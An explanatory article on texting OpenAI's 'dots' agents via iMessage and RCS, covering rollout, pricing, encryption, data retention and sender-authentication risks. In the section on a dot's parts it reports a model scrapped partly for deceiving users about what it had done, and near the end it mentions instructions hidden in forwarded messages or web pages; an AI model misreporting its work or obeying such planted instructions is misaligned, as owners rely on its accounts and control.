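# Texting a ChatGPT dot through iMessage and RCS

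## What ChatGPT dots are

A ChatGPT dot is a personal AI agent that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its conference for developers. On 28 October, it began letting some paying subscribers in the United States exchange text messages with their dots.

The texts travel through iMessage or RCS. iMessage is Apple's messaging service, which runs in the Messages app on its devices. RCS (Rich Communication Services) is the standard replacing SMS, the plain text messaging that mobile phones have offered since the 1990s. RCS adds photos, voice notes and read receipts. Dots were already available in ChatGPT and two workplace chat apps when the texting preview began.

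### From chats to agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files and apps. An ordinary ChatGPT chat can use some of the same tools, but after each answer it does nothing until the user writes again. Fidji Simo wrote the essay *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* as an OpenAI executive before dots existed. In it, she complained that chat leaves people to give specific instructions and work out for themselves what the AI can do. She thought agents had removed only part of that burden, since most of them "still need to be told what to do". She wanted assistants that start from a person's goals and don't wait for a prompt.

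OpenAI already sold ChatGPT Work, an agent for long assignments that falls between a chat and what Simo described. OpenAI announced it on 9 July 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), it can work through multi-step tasks, use files on the user's computer, visit websites in a built-in browser and run on a schedule. A scheduled task is the simplest form of unattended work, since the user writes an instruction once and ChatGPT carries it out at each set time.

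According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a job once somebody hands it over, while dots add continuous background monitoring and carry their context from one channel to another. But ChatGPT can also do some monitoring without dots. On the day OpenAI launched dots, it also introduced automations that start when something changes in a connected app, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. For instance, a user can have ChatGPT prepare a summary whenever new information arrives in a particular channel.

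The remaining difference is how much the user has to specify. An automation requires the user to name both the event and the response in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a dot's user as setting a goal, connecting some apps and deciding what the agent may do by itself. The dot then works out the steps, which may include some that nobody requested.

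### The parts of a dot

At launch every dot ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's language models. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, whose report is summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), noted that OpenAI had announced the day before that it was scrapping the newer GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues took pains to assure people that dots would use the older model, which the company considers much better aligned (closer in its behaviour to what its makers and users intend). Such deception matters more in a dot than in a chatbot, because someone who has been away for hours depends heavily on the dot's own account of what it did.

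The model that will run dots in future is less certain. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) says that dots will later move to GPT-6.1 Terra. But when OpenAI released Terra on 26 October, it named only ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, as places the model would run, so the switch is best treated as an unconfirmed plan.

Each dot has its own cloud computer, a virtual machine in a data centre, so it can keep working when its owner shuts a laptop or puts away a phone. The dot can open websites in the machine's browser and operate software much as a person would. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a dot can also work directly on the owner's laptop, but only with permission.

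Most of a dot's information about its owner's affairs comes through plugins, which are connections that let ChatGPT or a dot read from another app or act in it. For example, the iCloud plugins that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 27 October can search a user's email, look up the day's schedule and change calendar events. OpenAI said in its launch post, including the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that more than 4,000 apps were available. In *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, Сизов (2026) reported that there were more than 10,000 plugins by December, including Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart.

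The texting preview, in which a user and a dot text each other in their own conversation, is separate from the Apple Messages plugin, though the two are easy to confuse. On recent Macs, the plugin lets Codex and ChatGPT Work search the user's existing iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations and send messages from the user's own account, according to OpenAI's release notes for business customers.

A new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of the user's earlier conversations. It then adjusts to corrections and feedback as it works, according to OpenAI's help article *Getting started with your dot*. A long-standing ChatGPT user and a newcomer who set the same goal may therefore get rather different help.

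OpenAI presents all this as a coloured, fuzzy character that the owner can name. Newton's was a blue cloud called Kicker.

OpenAI has also previewed a separate product, "specialist" dots, which an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for a single defined job. Riley says the jobs OpenAI tested internally included procurement and invoice processing. The dot that a subscriber can text is the personal kind.

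### A task from start to finish

Keverenge describes one of OpenAI's launch demonstrations, in which a dot notices that the user is still working at dinner time, checks the calendar and sends two food-delivery options with prices. After the user chooses one, the dot shows the order details and waits for the user's approval before placing the order.

The user in this example made two decisions but never asked for dinner. Work that the owner does request follows the same course, except that the owner sends the first message. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, posted on 2 December, gives a longer-running case. A dot finds that a television the owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner agrees, starts a refund request. By then, the owner has probably stopped thinking about the purchase. A scheduled task could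 also do this, but only if the owner had thought to set one up.

Those examples come from the company, which had reason to pick ones that work. Newton tried a dot on real errands. It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help fill in a form for an insurance broker, it found the lease, looked things up on city websites and checked budget documents. That last errand perhaps best illustrates what the separate parts are for, because some of the answers were in private files and others were on the open web. Riley reports a similar case, in which a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and held it until he approved it.

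Newton called the product intuitive and highly capable. However, his testing was limited, and a few successful errands are not enough to show how often a dot gets one wrong. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

Owners can open their dot's cloud computer at any time to see what is on it, and they can pause the dot altogether. A screen called Activity View lets them follow work in progress and redirect it, according to Keverenge's account of the launch. In December OpenAI added an overview of everything the dot is monitoring or working on, where users can check results and delete tasks, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news digest. These controls depend on the owner choosing to look, while separate checks, such as approvals and OpenAI's automatic review of sensitive actions, apply either way.

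### Where an owner can reach a dot

At first, owners could message or call their dot in ChatGPT, on a computer or phone, and message it in Slack or Microsoft Teams. The dot keeps its context across these channels, so a project that begins in ChatGPT can move to a team in Slack without a new briefing. OpenAI's staff have used dots similarly. Riley writes that when someone reports a bug in the company's Slack, the dots start investigating at once.

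OpenAI's launch publicity included texting as another way to reach a dot, but Keverenge listed it as "coming soon" on launch day, and it arrived a month later. By December, owners could also call their dot through CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards, and OpenAI was planning to give each dot an email address so that people could copy the dot into email threads.

### Who can have one, and at what price

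OpenAI released dots in stages. The dates below come from its release notes, help article and December post, except the date of the November test, which comes from *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland; Business Premium customers; Enterprise customers whose administrators switched on a beta |
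| November | Selected Plus subscribers, as a test |
| 18 November | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces by default, unless an administrator opts out |
| 2 December | Plus subscribers worldwide; users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland across the eligible plans |

By 2 December, OpenAI's list of eligible plans also included Business Standard, which did not have dots at launch. Personal subscribers must be 18 or older. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) points out that the Free and Go plans still do not include a dot. The rollout on Plus is gradual, so some eligible subscribers may not see theirs yet.

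Cost explains much of this order. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Pro was the only personal plan to include dots at first because they need a great deal of computing power, and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn what people do with them. Unlike a chat, an agent that works around the clock runs up computing costs even while its owner is asleep. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, credited the December expansion to more efficient models. Altman has said that people should expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". OpenAI also faced competition from Meta, which had released its own personal agent, Muse, in the United States three weeks before dots launched.

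Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Pro has three tiers, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and OpenAI created the $500 tier on the same day as dots. The December change therefore lowered the minimum price of a dot for an individual from $100 to $20 a month. OpenAI still limits texting to Pro subscribers in the United States, so an American who wants to text a dot has to pay at least $100 a month.

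These prices are for a subscription, and how much work a dot may do within one is not yet settled. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots against a plan's usage allowance. In December, the allowances on Plus, Pro and Business were still temporarily larger than normal, oaoage reports, and Enterprise customers had free use until 13 January 2027, with billing to start the next day.

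## What the texting feature does

OpenAI announced texting on 28 October 2026 in a post on X and an entry in its release notes. The entry appears in English in *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار* (2026), the Persian edition of the notes. OpenAI calls texting a beta there, though press reports mostly call it a preview. The beta was "starting to roll out" to Pro users in the United States, so eligible subscribers could still have to wait. OpenAI did not offer it to Business Premium customers, although they had had dots since September.

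To turn texting on, an owner opens the dot's profile in ChatGPT and selects "Texting". The phone must have iMessage switched on if it is an iPhone, or RCS if it is an Android. The dot then appears as a contact in the phone's messaging app, according to TecStudio's *OpenAI libera ChatGPT dot no iMessage e RCS* (2026). The owner can text it there without opening ChatGPT, and the dot can text first when it has a relevant update. Linq, a messaging company, sends and receives the dot's texts for OpenAI. TecStudio adds that iMessage should, in theory, let people reach a dot from an Apple Watch, but OpenAI has not confirmed support for the watch.

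Plus subscribers could not text their dots when they first got access to them. OpenAI's post of 2 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026), lists texting as a way to reach a dot only "if you're an eligible Pro user". ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for dots, also began with Pro subscribers in the United States, on 13 November, but by 2 December American Plus subscribers could use it too.

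Whether texting is available outside the United States is slightly less clear. Pro subscribers in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland gained dots on 2 December, but OpenAI did not specify in that day's post which countries' Pro users could text them. It did not announce texting anywhere new, so the October limit to the United States is the latest one it has given.

### Photos and voice notes

According to OpenAI's release note, the dot can exchange texts only with its owner. The note does not mention photos or voice notes, and press reports differ on which of the two can send them.

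Begeek's *Les Dots d'OpenAI deviennent accessibles par SMS* (2026) reports that a dot can receive text, photos and voice notes. TecStudio and Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*, also say the owner sends them. Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, instead says the dot sends updates that can include "text, photos, and voice notes".

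Both could be true, since a messaging service can carry photos in each direction. The evidence is better that owners can send photos and voice notes, though the three reports of this are based on the same announcement and aren't separate confirmations. TecStudio discloses that it used AI to help write its article, and it lists a report by the Apple news site 9to5Mac as its source. Sood's account is the only evidence that the dot can send photos and voice notes. Owners can reasonably expect to be able to send a picture, but it is less certain that they will receive one.

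### What the dot remembers from one channel to the next

An owner has one dot, however many apps they use to reach it. OpenAI says that texting "shares the same memory and plugins" as the dot in the ChatGPT app. An owner who has connected a calendar in ChatGPT can text the dot to ask when they are free on Thursday, without connecting the calendar again. A preference they mentioned in a chat months ago should still apply.

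TecStudio reports that tasks also stay active when an owner switches between the app and texting. The task overview that OpenAI added to the dot's profile in December covers ChatGPT, Slack and text together. This makes it easier to keep track of several tasks than in a text thread, where a request from last week may be forty messages up.

The dot's memory is shared, but OpenAI does not say in its release note whether texts appear word for word in ChatGPT's history or whether an owner can later open a texted photo there. The sharing works in both directions, so something an owner mentions in a casual text may affect what the dot writes for them in Slack. OpenAI describes no separate memory for texts.

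Turning on texting doesn't give the dot or OpenAI access to the owner's other text conversations, according to the release note. This fits with how the feature works, because the dot takes part in a single conversation, like a friend who can't see the owner's other threads. The dot sees what someone else wrote only if the owner shares it, for instance by pasting in a message or sending a screenshot. The other person's words then go to OpenAI too, whether or not that person would have agreed.

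The assurance is also limited to texting. A dot with an email plugin can still read email, and its owner can ask about that email by text.

### An illustration

Sood suggests a price watch as a typical use of texting. The following invented case shows how such a task could move between three channels.

Dana, a Pro subscriber in Chicago, runs a small design studio and wants a projector for its meeting room. On Monday she opens ChatGPT on her laptop, names a projector model and asks her dot to tell her if the price falls below $600. After she closes the laptop, the dot keeps checking the price from its cloud computer.

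On Wednesday a shop cuts the projector's price to $549, and the dot texts Dana the news with a link. She is in the meeting room and isn't sure the projector will work with the old cable in the wall, so she replies with a photo of the plug. She doesn't need to explain which projector she means. The dot recognises the plug as VGA, an older video connector, finds that the projector has only HDMI sockets, and tells her she will need a converter, which costs about $20.

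Back at her desk, Dana opens Slack, where her business partner approves equipment purchases. She asks the dot to draft a request for the projector and the converter, with their prices. The dot includes the model she chose on Monday and the problem it found on Wednesday, and Dana posts the request. She then deletes the price watch from the dot's profile in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has described most of these steps, including the unprompted text and the shared context. It is less certain that the dot can read the photo, for the reasons above. Even if it can, the memory that reaches Slack may hold only the conclusion about the plug. If Dana's partner asked to see the plug, Dana might have to upload the photo again.

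### The Apple Messages plugin

Texting lets the owner have a conversation with the dot. The Apple Messages plugin, which OpenAI released on 20 August, about two months before texting, instead lets ChatGPT work on the user's conversations with other people.

OpenAI says the plugin runs in the ChatGPT desktop app and needs a Mac with Apple silicon. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* lists some of OpenAI's suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to find birthdays in old messages and add them to a calendar, or to reply to a friend with times for dinner.

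The feature requires the user to grant ChatGPT Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets one program read other programs' files, as well as access to contact names and automation tools. ChatGPT then controls Messages through AppleScript, Apple's language for automating apps, and the Mac's Accessibility settings, which let one program operate another's buttons and menus. MacRumors did not know whether Apple had any part in developing the plugin. Apple and OpenAI are in court over Apple's accusation that OpenAI stole trade secrets.

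By default, the user must approve each message and its recipients before ChatGPT sends it, and OpenAI warns against granting approval permanently. That warning is sensible, since a mistaken text from the plugin goes to a friend or colleague under the user's name, whereas one from a dot goes only to its owner.

iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's guide, the plugin also doesn't let users reach ChatGPT remotely through Messages. Somebody on a train can't use it to text the ChatGPT app on a Mac at home, but they can text a dot from anywhere their phone has service.

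Texting a dot does not expose an existing message history the way the plugin can. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user explicitly asks, and does not automatically upload or index the message history. But Fortune points out that when one person installs it, an AI can search years of their chats, including messages from friends and relatives who never consented. Walsh, whom Fortune interviewed, objected that the people he texts would never learn "that I have a third party inside that application".

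An owner who also uses the plugin has reason to be more careful. OpenAI says that a dot can start and manage tasks in Codex and ChatGPT Work, and the plugin works in both. Neither the October release note nor the December post covers whether a dot could search the owner's messages through such a task. OpenAI's statement that texting gives a dot no access to other conversations may well be accurate, but it doesn't rule out access through the plugin on a Mac that has it installed.

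### Notifications and other ways to text

Before dots could text, ChatGPT could already alert people through scheduled tasks and Pulse, which prepares personalised updates. Those alerts come from the ChatGPT app, not Messages, according to *Can ChatGPT text me?*, a guide from Pally, which sells a competing assistant. A notification generally takes the user back into the app, while a dot's text stays in a conversation where the owner can answer it at once or find it later. Silencing the ChatGPT app probably won't silence the dot, because its texts arrive through the phone's messaging app.

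Americans can also text 1-800-ChatGPT, a service that OpenAI calls experimental and offers by phone call and on WhatsApp too. Pally says it answers by SMS but never starts a conversation. People can call it without an account. A dot, by contrast, belongs to one subscriber and can use that subscriber's memory and plugins.

On Android, owners text their dot over RCS in an app such as Google Messages. The dot texts only its owner, and the feature does not let ChatGPT use the app to text the owner's contacts. OpenAI's release notes for October and November list no ChatGPT feature that texts other people from an Android phone.

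### What OpenAI has left unsaid

OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index has general articles on setting up a dot and on dots' privacy and security, but none specifically about texting. The October release note and the December post leave several practical questions unanswered.

OpenAI does not mention group chats by name in either. Its rule that only the owner and the dot can text each other appears to exclude them, but OpenAI does not explain what would happen if an owner tried to add the dot to a family group. ChatGPT's own group chats are not a substitute, because OpenAI began retiring them on 9 July.

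OpenAI also doesn't say whether an owner can link both a work phone and a personal one, or how to move the conversation to a new number. The setup instructions refer to "your iPhone" or "your Android phone".

OpenAI requires iMessage or RCS at setup but does not say whether a dot would receive or answer a message sent as SMS. Phones often fall back to SMS when iMessage or RCS is unavailable, for example where data coverage is poor, so an owner with an urgent instruction would do better to check that it went through or to use the ChatGPT app. Begeek's headline seems to use "SMS" loosely to mean texting, since the article gives the same iMessage and RCS requirement.

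OpenAI has not stated a limit on the number of texts or a separate price for them. Under its general terms for dots, however, tasks that a dot starts or manages in Codex or ChatGPT Work, such as analysing files on the owner's computer, count towards the plan's usage allowance. A one-line text that starts such a task could therefore use much more of the allowance than its length suggests.

OpenAI explains how to turn texting on but not how to turn it off. The obvious place to look is the "Texting" screen in the dot's profile, but neither OpenAI document describes an off switch there. Owners can pause a dot at any time, as Thesis9 notes, but someone who only wanted fewer texts would also interrupt the dot's other work.

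## How iMessage and RCS carry the messages, and who can read them

A text to a dot passes through at least three companies. Apple carries it from an iPhone, and Google or the mobile operator carries it from an Android phone. Linq, the messaging company that OpenAI uses, then passes it to OpenAI, where the dot reads it. The reply comes back the same way.

Linq, a startup in Birmingham, Alabama, sells an API (a way for one company's software to use another's) that sends and receives iMessage, RCS and SMS messages. ContentGrip's *Linq raises $20M to expand AI messaging infrastructure for brands* reported that Linq handled more than 30 million messages a month when it raised the $20 million. Linq's *iMessage API* lists two other AI assistants, Poke and Lindy, as customers, so similar products were already using the service when OpenAI joined.

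### What encryption hides

Encryption in transit protects a message on one leg of its journey, such as from a phone to a server. The server then decrypts it, so the company that runs the server can read it. End-to-end encryption keeps the message scrambled from the sender's device to the recipient's, and the companies in between have no key. Encryption in storage protects saved copies from somebody who steals a disk, but not from a company that holds the key.

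None of these hides a message from its recipient. When someone texts a dot, the recipient is software on OpenAI's computers, which needs the readable text to reply.

### From an iPhone to the dot

OpenAI has confirmed Linq's role, but its release note doesn't describe each step of a message's route. The likely route below is based on how iMessage normally works and how other customers connect to Linq.

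1. The owner sends a text. The iPhone gets the encryption keys for the dot's address from Apple's directory and uses them to encrypt the text.
2. Apple's servers pass on the encrypted text. Apple cannot read it, but it has to know where to deliver it.
3. A device or program on Linq's side receives the text and decrypts it.
4. Linq forwards the text to OpenAI, probably by webhook, an automatic request from one company's server to another's when something happens.
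5. OpenAI matches the text to the owner's account, and the dot reads it.
6. OpenAI gives the dot's reply to Linq. Linq's side encrypts it for the owner's devices, and Apple delivers it.

The third step is a fairly strong inference. In *Launch HN*, Gary and Ian introduced Chert, a service similar to Linq, and wrote that iMessage "does not have a native API like SMS/RCS". A company therefore can't connect its server to ordinary iMessage as it would to SMS. Something on the company's side has to take part as an iMessage user with its own keys, and iMessage's end-to-end encryption stops there. If Linq works this way, the encryption ends at Linq, before the messages reach OpenAI.

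The evidence for the webhook is better. Sim's *Send iMessage, SMS, and RCS messages and manage conversations with Linq* describes customers connecting with a single Linq key and subscribing to webhook events. Plushcap, summarising a Linq blog post, adds that customers can check a signature on each webhook. The signature shows that the request came from Linq unaltered, but it doesn't hide the text, so the request also needs encryption in transit.

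Mozilla Foundation's *iMessage Privacy Review* points out that Apple routes messages through its own directory service and could easily find out who is messaging whom. Even if Apple cannot read the messages, this could reveal that someone uses a dot and how often they text it. That is much less than the contents would reveal, though some people may care about it.

### From an Android phone to the dot

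The GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, publishes the RCS standard, and carriers offer the service. Google makes the most common Android app for RCS and also runs RCS servers for carriers. A text from an Android phone goes to one of these servers, then to Linq, and then to OpenAI.

RCS encrypts the text between the phone and the server, but end-to-end encryption works only if both ends support it. For years, Google Messages could provide it between Android users, and iMessage provided it between Apple users, but texts between iPhones and Android phones didn't have it. *iPhone-to-Android Texts Are Finally Encrypted* (Truță, 2026) reports that Apple began rolling out end-to-end encrypted RCS in May 2026, as a beta in iOS 26.5. Apple developed it with Google and the GSMA.

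The feature uses version 3.0 of the GSMA's Universal Profile, the specification that phone makers and carriers follow. That version adopts Messaging Layer Security, an open standard that lets devices agree on encryption keys. Gotechtor explains that both people's carriers must support version 3.0 and that a small lock appears in the conversation when encryption is working. Cult of Mac reports that the three largest American carriers, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, already supported it when iOS 26.5 came out.

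This progress may make little difference for dots. OpenAI tells iPhone owners to turn on iMessage, so their texts shouldn't need RCS. An Android owner's text would depend on the new iPhone feature only if Linq received it on an iPhone, which is possible but unconfirmed. Otherwise, the result depends on the kind of RCS account Linq uses for the dot.

SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so if a phone fell back to it, the carrier could read the owner's text.

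### Personal and business accounts

Apple and Google each offer companies a separate way to message customers, with weaker encryption than the best that two people can get.

With Apple Messages for Business, a company talks to customers inside the Messages app, usually through a specialist provider. According to Apple, the customer's phone encrypts each message and sends it to Apple's servers, which decrypt it in memory and forward it to the business over another encrypted connection. Apple also gives the business a made-up identifier instead of the customer's phone number.

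Google's RCS for Business also relies on partners. Google's page *Jio Haptik* describes one of them, an Indian company whose AI agents chat with brands' customers over RCS. Google encrypts these messages in transit between the phone and its servers, and separately between its servers and the partner, so Google's systems can read the text in between.

A dot could in principle use either kind of account. The table shows who could read a text in each case.

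| Route | Apple, Google or the carrier | Linq's systems | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage, personal account | Cannot read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Apple Messages for Business | Apple's servers decrypt it briefly | Can read it | Can read it |
| RCS, personal account, end-to-end encrypted | Cannot read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| RCS, personal account, not end-to-end encrypted | Google or the carrier can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
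| RCS for Business | Google's systems can read it | Can read it | Can read it |

For iMessage, the personal route is more likely. The Biggish's *Linq raises $20M for iMessage API* says Linq's main attraction is that assistants can send the blue bubbles of ordinary iMessage instead of grey business messages. But this is how Linq sells its service in general, and OpenAI has not said which kind of account it chose for dots. The evidence on RCS is even weaker, because Linq's description of its API doesn't distinguish personal accounts from business ones.

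On an iPhone, blue bubbles suggest that the conversation uses ordinary iMessage. On Android, a lock in Google Messages would suggest that messages are end-to-end encrypted as far as Linq. Neither sign would show what happens to messages after they reach Linq.

### Does encryption secure the texts?

TecStudio reports that OpenAI designed texting to be secure "com criptografia via iMessage ou RCS" (with encryption via iMessage or RCS). TecStudio's stated source, Hall (2026), *OpenAI expanding ChatGPT dot access to iMessage and RCS*, quotes the announcement as "Safe, secure texting via iMessage or RCS". Neither that wording nor the release note's "safely and securely" mentions encryption. TecStudio seems to have added the word, perhaps because iMessage is known for encryption.

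The claim is partly right. Both systems encrypt a text on its way from the phone, which protects it from someone snooping on a café's Wi-Fi. But OpenAI receives every text in readable form, and Linq's systems almost certainly do too, so the conversation isn't private in the way an encrypted chat between two friends is.

Sood relays another easily misread assurance, that the conversation is strictly between the owner and the dot. The equivalent sentence in the release note is about who can send texts, and it doesn't mean that no company handles them.

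Linq's *For AI assistants* makes a bolder claim, that all user data "is encrypted and is inaccessible even to Linq". This could be true of stored messages if only the customer, here OpenAI, held the key. It is harder to see how it could be true during delivery. If Linq's side decrypts an iMessage to forward it, the readable text exists, if only briefly, on a system that Linq operates. Linq could keep its own employees from accessing that system, but it doesn't explain how.

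Linq also says it has a SOC 2 Type II certification. For this, an outside auditor checks over several months whether a company follows its stated security controls. The certification is useful evidence of good practice, but it doesn't show that Linq is technically unable to read messages.

OpenAI says it carried out extensive penetration testing (attempts to break in to find weaknesses) as part of the partnership, using its most advanced models and outside security firms. It gives no results in the release note. The tests look for ways intruders could get in, so even a perfect result wouldn't change the fact that Linq and OpenAI handle the texts by design.

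### What OpenAI keeps and trains on

OpenAI's release note on texting has no separate rules for keeping texts or using them to train models. A dot is part of ChatGPT, and OpenAI offers texting only to Pro subscribers, who have individual accounts, so ChatGPT's general rules for individual accounts probably apply. These differ from the rules for business workspaces.

OpenAI may train its models on what individuals write in ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. They can do so by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's data controls. Anonyome's *ChatGPT privacy* warns that this affects only future chats and doesn't prevent OpenAI's staff from seeing conversations. For older material, Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* says users can send a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, though OpenAI may refuse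 it. Because nothing removes what a model has already learned, an owner who doesn't want OpenAI to train on their texts would need to turn the setting off before sending the first one.

Memory has its own settings, separate from those for training models that everyone uses, so a dot may still remember its owner's texts after the owner opts out of training.

Anonyome says that OpenAI stores chats until the user deletes them and for 30 days afterward. It was describing a privacy policy that OpenAI revised in February 2026, seven months before dots launched. The rule may well cover texts too, but they may not appear in ChatGPT's history for a dot's owner to delete.

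For another of its phone services, OpenAI says in *1-800-ChatGPT* that it stores calls and their transcripts for a limited period and may review them for safety and to prevent abuse. The release note has no such statement about texts to a dot.

OpenAI doesn't say in the release note how long Linq keeps its copies of texts, photos or voice notes, or whether deleting something in ChatGPT also deletes it at Linq. OpenAI does make a general promise never to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers or marketing partners. Passing texts to Linq for delivery is consistent with that promise.

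### What stays on the phone and in backups

The conversation also stays on the owner's phone, in the Messages app or its Android equivalent. Deleting it there removes the owner's copy but not OpenAI's. Likewise, someone who deletes a chat in ChatGPT should not expect the matching texts to disappear from their phone.

iPhone owners often have more than one copy. Apple can sync messages to an owner's iPad and Mac, and an iCloud backup may hold a copy or the key to one. Under Apple's standard settings, Apple can unlock message backups, for example to help a customer who has lost a phone. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, takes that ability away. Android phones can also include messages in a backup to the owner's Google account.

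These copies matter because a dot's texts can reveal more than an ordinary chat. A dot with access to email and a calendar might text a summary of a medical appointment or a contract. Those details remain in the message history and any backup of it, even if the owner later disconnects the email plugin.

The Apple Messages plugin searches the messages stored on a Mac, according to The Rundown AI's *How To Connect ChatGPT to iMessage (and What It Can Do)*. If a conversation with a dot has synced to that Mac, ChatGPT could presumably search it too.

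### The Freedom of the Press Foundation's concerns

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that trains journalists in digital security, criticised that plugin in August. In the foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, Martin Shelton accepted that iMessage and, increasingly, RCS encrypt messages end to end. But he argued that AI tools that control people's devices and apps could undermine the promise of that encryption. People don't always know whether someone they are texting has given a company's chatbot access to the conversation or allowed a message to be sent to a third party.

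Wire, a messaging company with a commercial interest in the comparison, also says that the encryption works and that the privacy problem begins after a recipient's device has decrypted the message. Someone who chose iMessage for its security can't control what the other person installs. Ben (2026) notes in *ChatGPT darf jetzt iMessages lesen und verschicken* that SMS and RCS conversations sync from an iPhone to the Mac, so friends with Android phones have the same exposure.

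Shelton's worry about a hidden chatbot hardly applies to texting a dot, because the owner set up the conversation, knows an AI is at the other end, and is the only person taking part.

The worry about third parties still applies when an owner forwards a friend's words. Suppose a journalist receives a tip over iMessage and texts a screenshot of it to a dot, asking for help checking a date. The source's message reached the journalist under end-to-end encryption, but OpenAI now has a copy and Linq has handled one. The source would have no way of knowing. This is the same kind of risk as with the plugin, but smaller.

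An owner's texts have to reach OpenAI before the dot can do anything with them, so OpenAI's assurance that the plugin works locally by default doesn't apply to dots.

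## Who can give a dot instructions by text

A dot can safely act on a text only if the owner sent it and the instructions the dot follows are the owner's own. Someone who steals the owner's phone can send texts from it. Even when the owner still has the phone, a forwarded message or a web page can contain someone else's instructions, which the dot might follow.

### A phone number in place of a login

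Texting a dot doesn't require a password, whereas opening ChatGPT on a new computer requires signing in. Each text includes the sender's phone number or, on iMessage, sometimes an email address that belongs to an Apple Account. OpenAI matches that number or email address to a ChatGPT account, and the dot treats the text as coming from its owner.

Other companies verify the sender's identity. With RCS, the carrier or Google confirms that the number belongs to the SIM card in the phone. With iMessage, Apple confirms that the device is signed in to the right account. Since iMessage also works on iPads and Macs, any of the owner's devices can usually send from the same address. A parent whose children use the family iPad may unintentionally give them access to the dot.

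The owner has to be signed in to ChatGPT to link a phone. OpenAI's October release note doesn't explain how the company confirms that the phone is theirs, or whether it checks again later. To verify accounts, OpenAI sends a code by SMS or, in some places, WhatsApp, according to *What does phone verification look like?*. It rejects landlines and internet phone numbers because of their links to fraud, according to *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*. Texting may work differently, and a code would only show who had the phone on the day of the setup.

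OpenAI's rule that only the owner can text a dot still provides a lot of protection. A stranger texting from an unknown number should not be able to reach the dot, whereas anyone who knows the owner's email address can send text to an inbox that the dot reads.

### An unlocked phone in someone else's hands

If the owner leaves an unlocked phone on a café table, whoever picks it up can open the thread and ask the dot to summarise the week's email or say when the owner will be away from home. Nothing in the text itself would show that someone else typed it.

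If a stranger gets hold of the owner's phone, the ChatGPT app on it is probably signed in too, so texting may add only a little risk. But some of the app's protections don't seem to cover the text thread. On 20 October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide selected ChatGPT conversations behind a PIN or the device's own authentication. That lock has no obvious effect in the phone's messaging app, where the thread is. The security history that OpenAI added in September lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings. A text from the owner's usual phone is none of these, so the owner would have to spot the stranger's requests in the thread itself, where the stranger may have deleted them.

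Payments have a stronger check. Before a dot pays with ChatGPT Wallet, the owner has to authorise the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes. Someone who only has the phone can't approve a purchase. But a jealous partner or nosy colleague may only want to read private information, which doesn't involve a payment.

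### SIM swaps and old numbers

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes someone at a carrier to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal holds. The victim's phone loses service, and the criminal receives the victim's calls and texts.

The criminal could then set up RCS with the number on another Android phone, or try to register it for iMessage on another iPhone. If OpenAI checks only the number, the dot would accept the criminal's texts. The criminal would also need the dot's address, but dots text their owners unprompted, so the next update could reveal it. The old thread would stay on the victim's phone, but the criminal might be able to get much of its content from the dot's memory. On iMessage, the new phone would have new encryption keys, which Linq or OpenAI could treat as a warning. OpenAI doesn't say in the release note whether either company does this.

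A SIM swap may also put the owner's ChatGPT login at risk, depending partly on how the owner signed up. OpenAI sends password resets by SMS to people who signed up by phone, according to its article on phone-only accounts, so a criminal who controls the number could receive one. These users can turn on multi-factor authentication after linking an email address, which Pro subscribers must verify anyway. A victim who is still signed in on a computer could open ChatGPT there and pause the dot.

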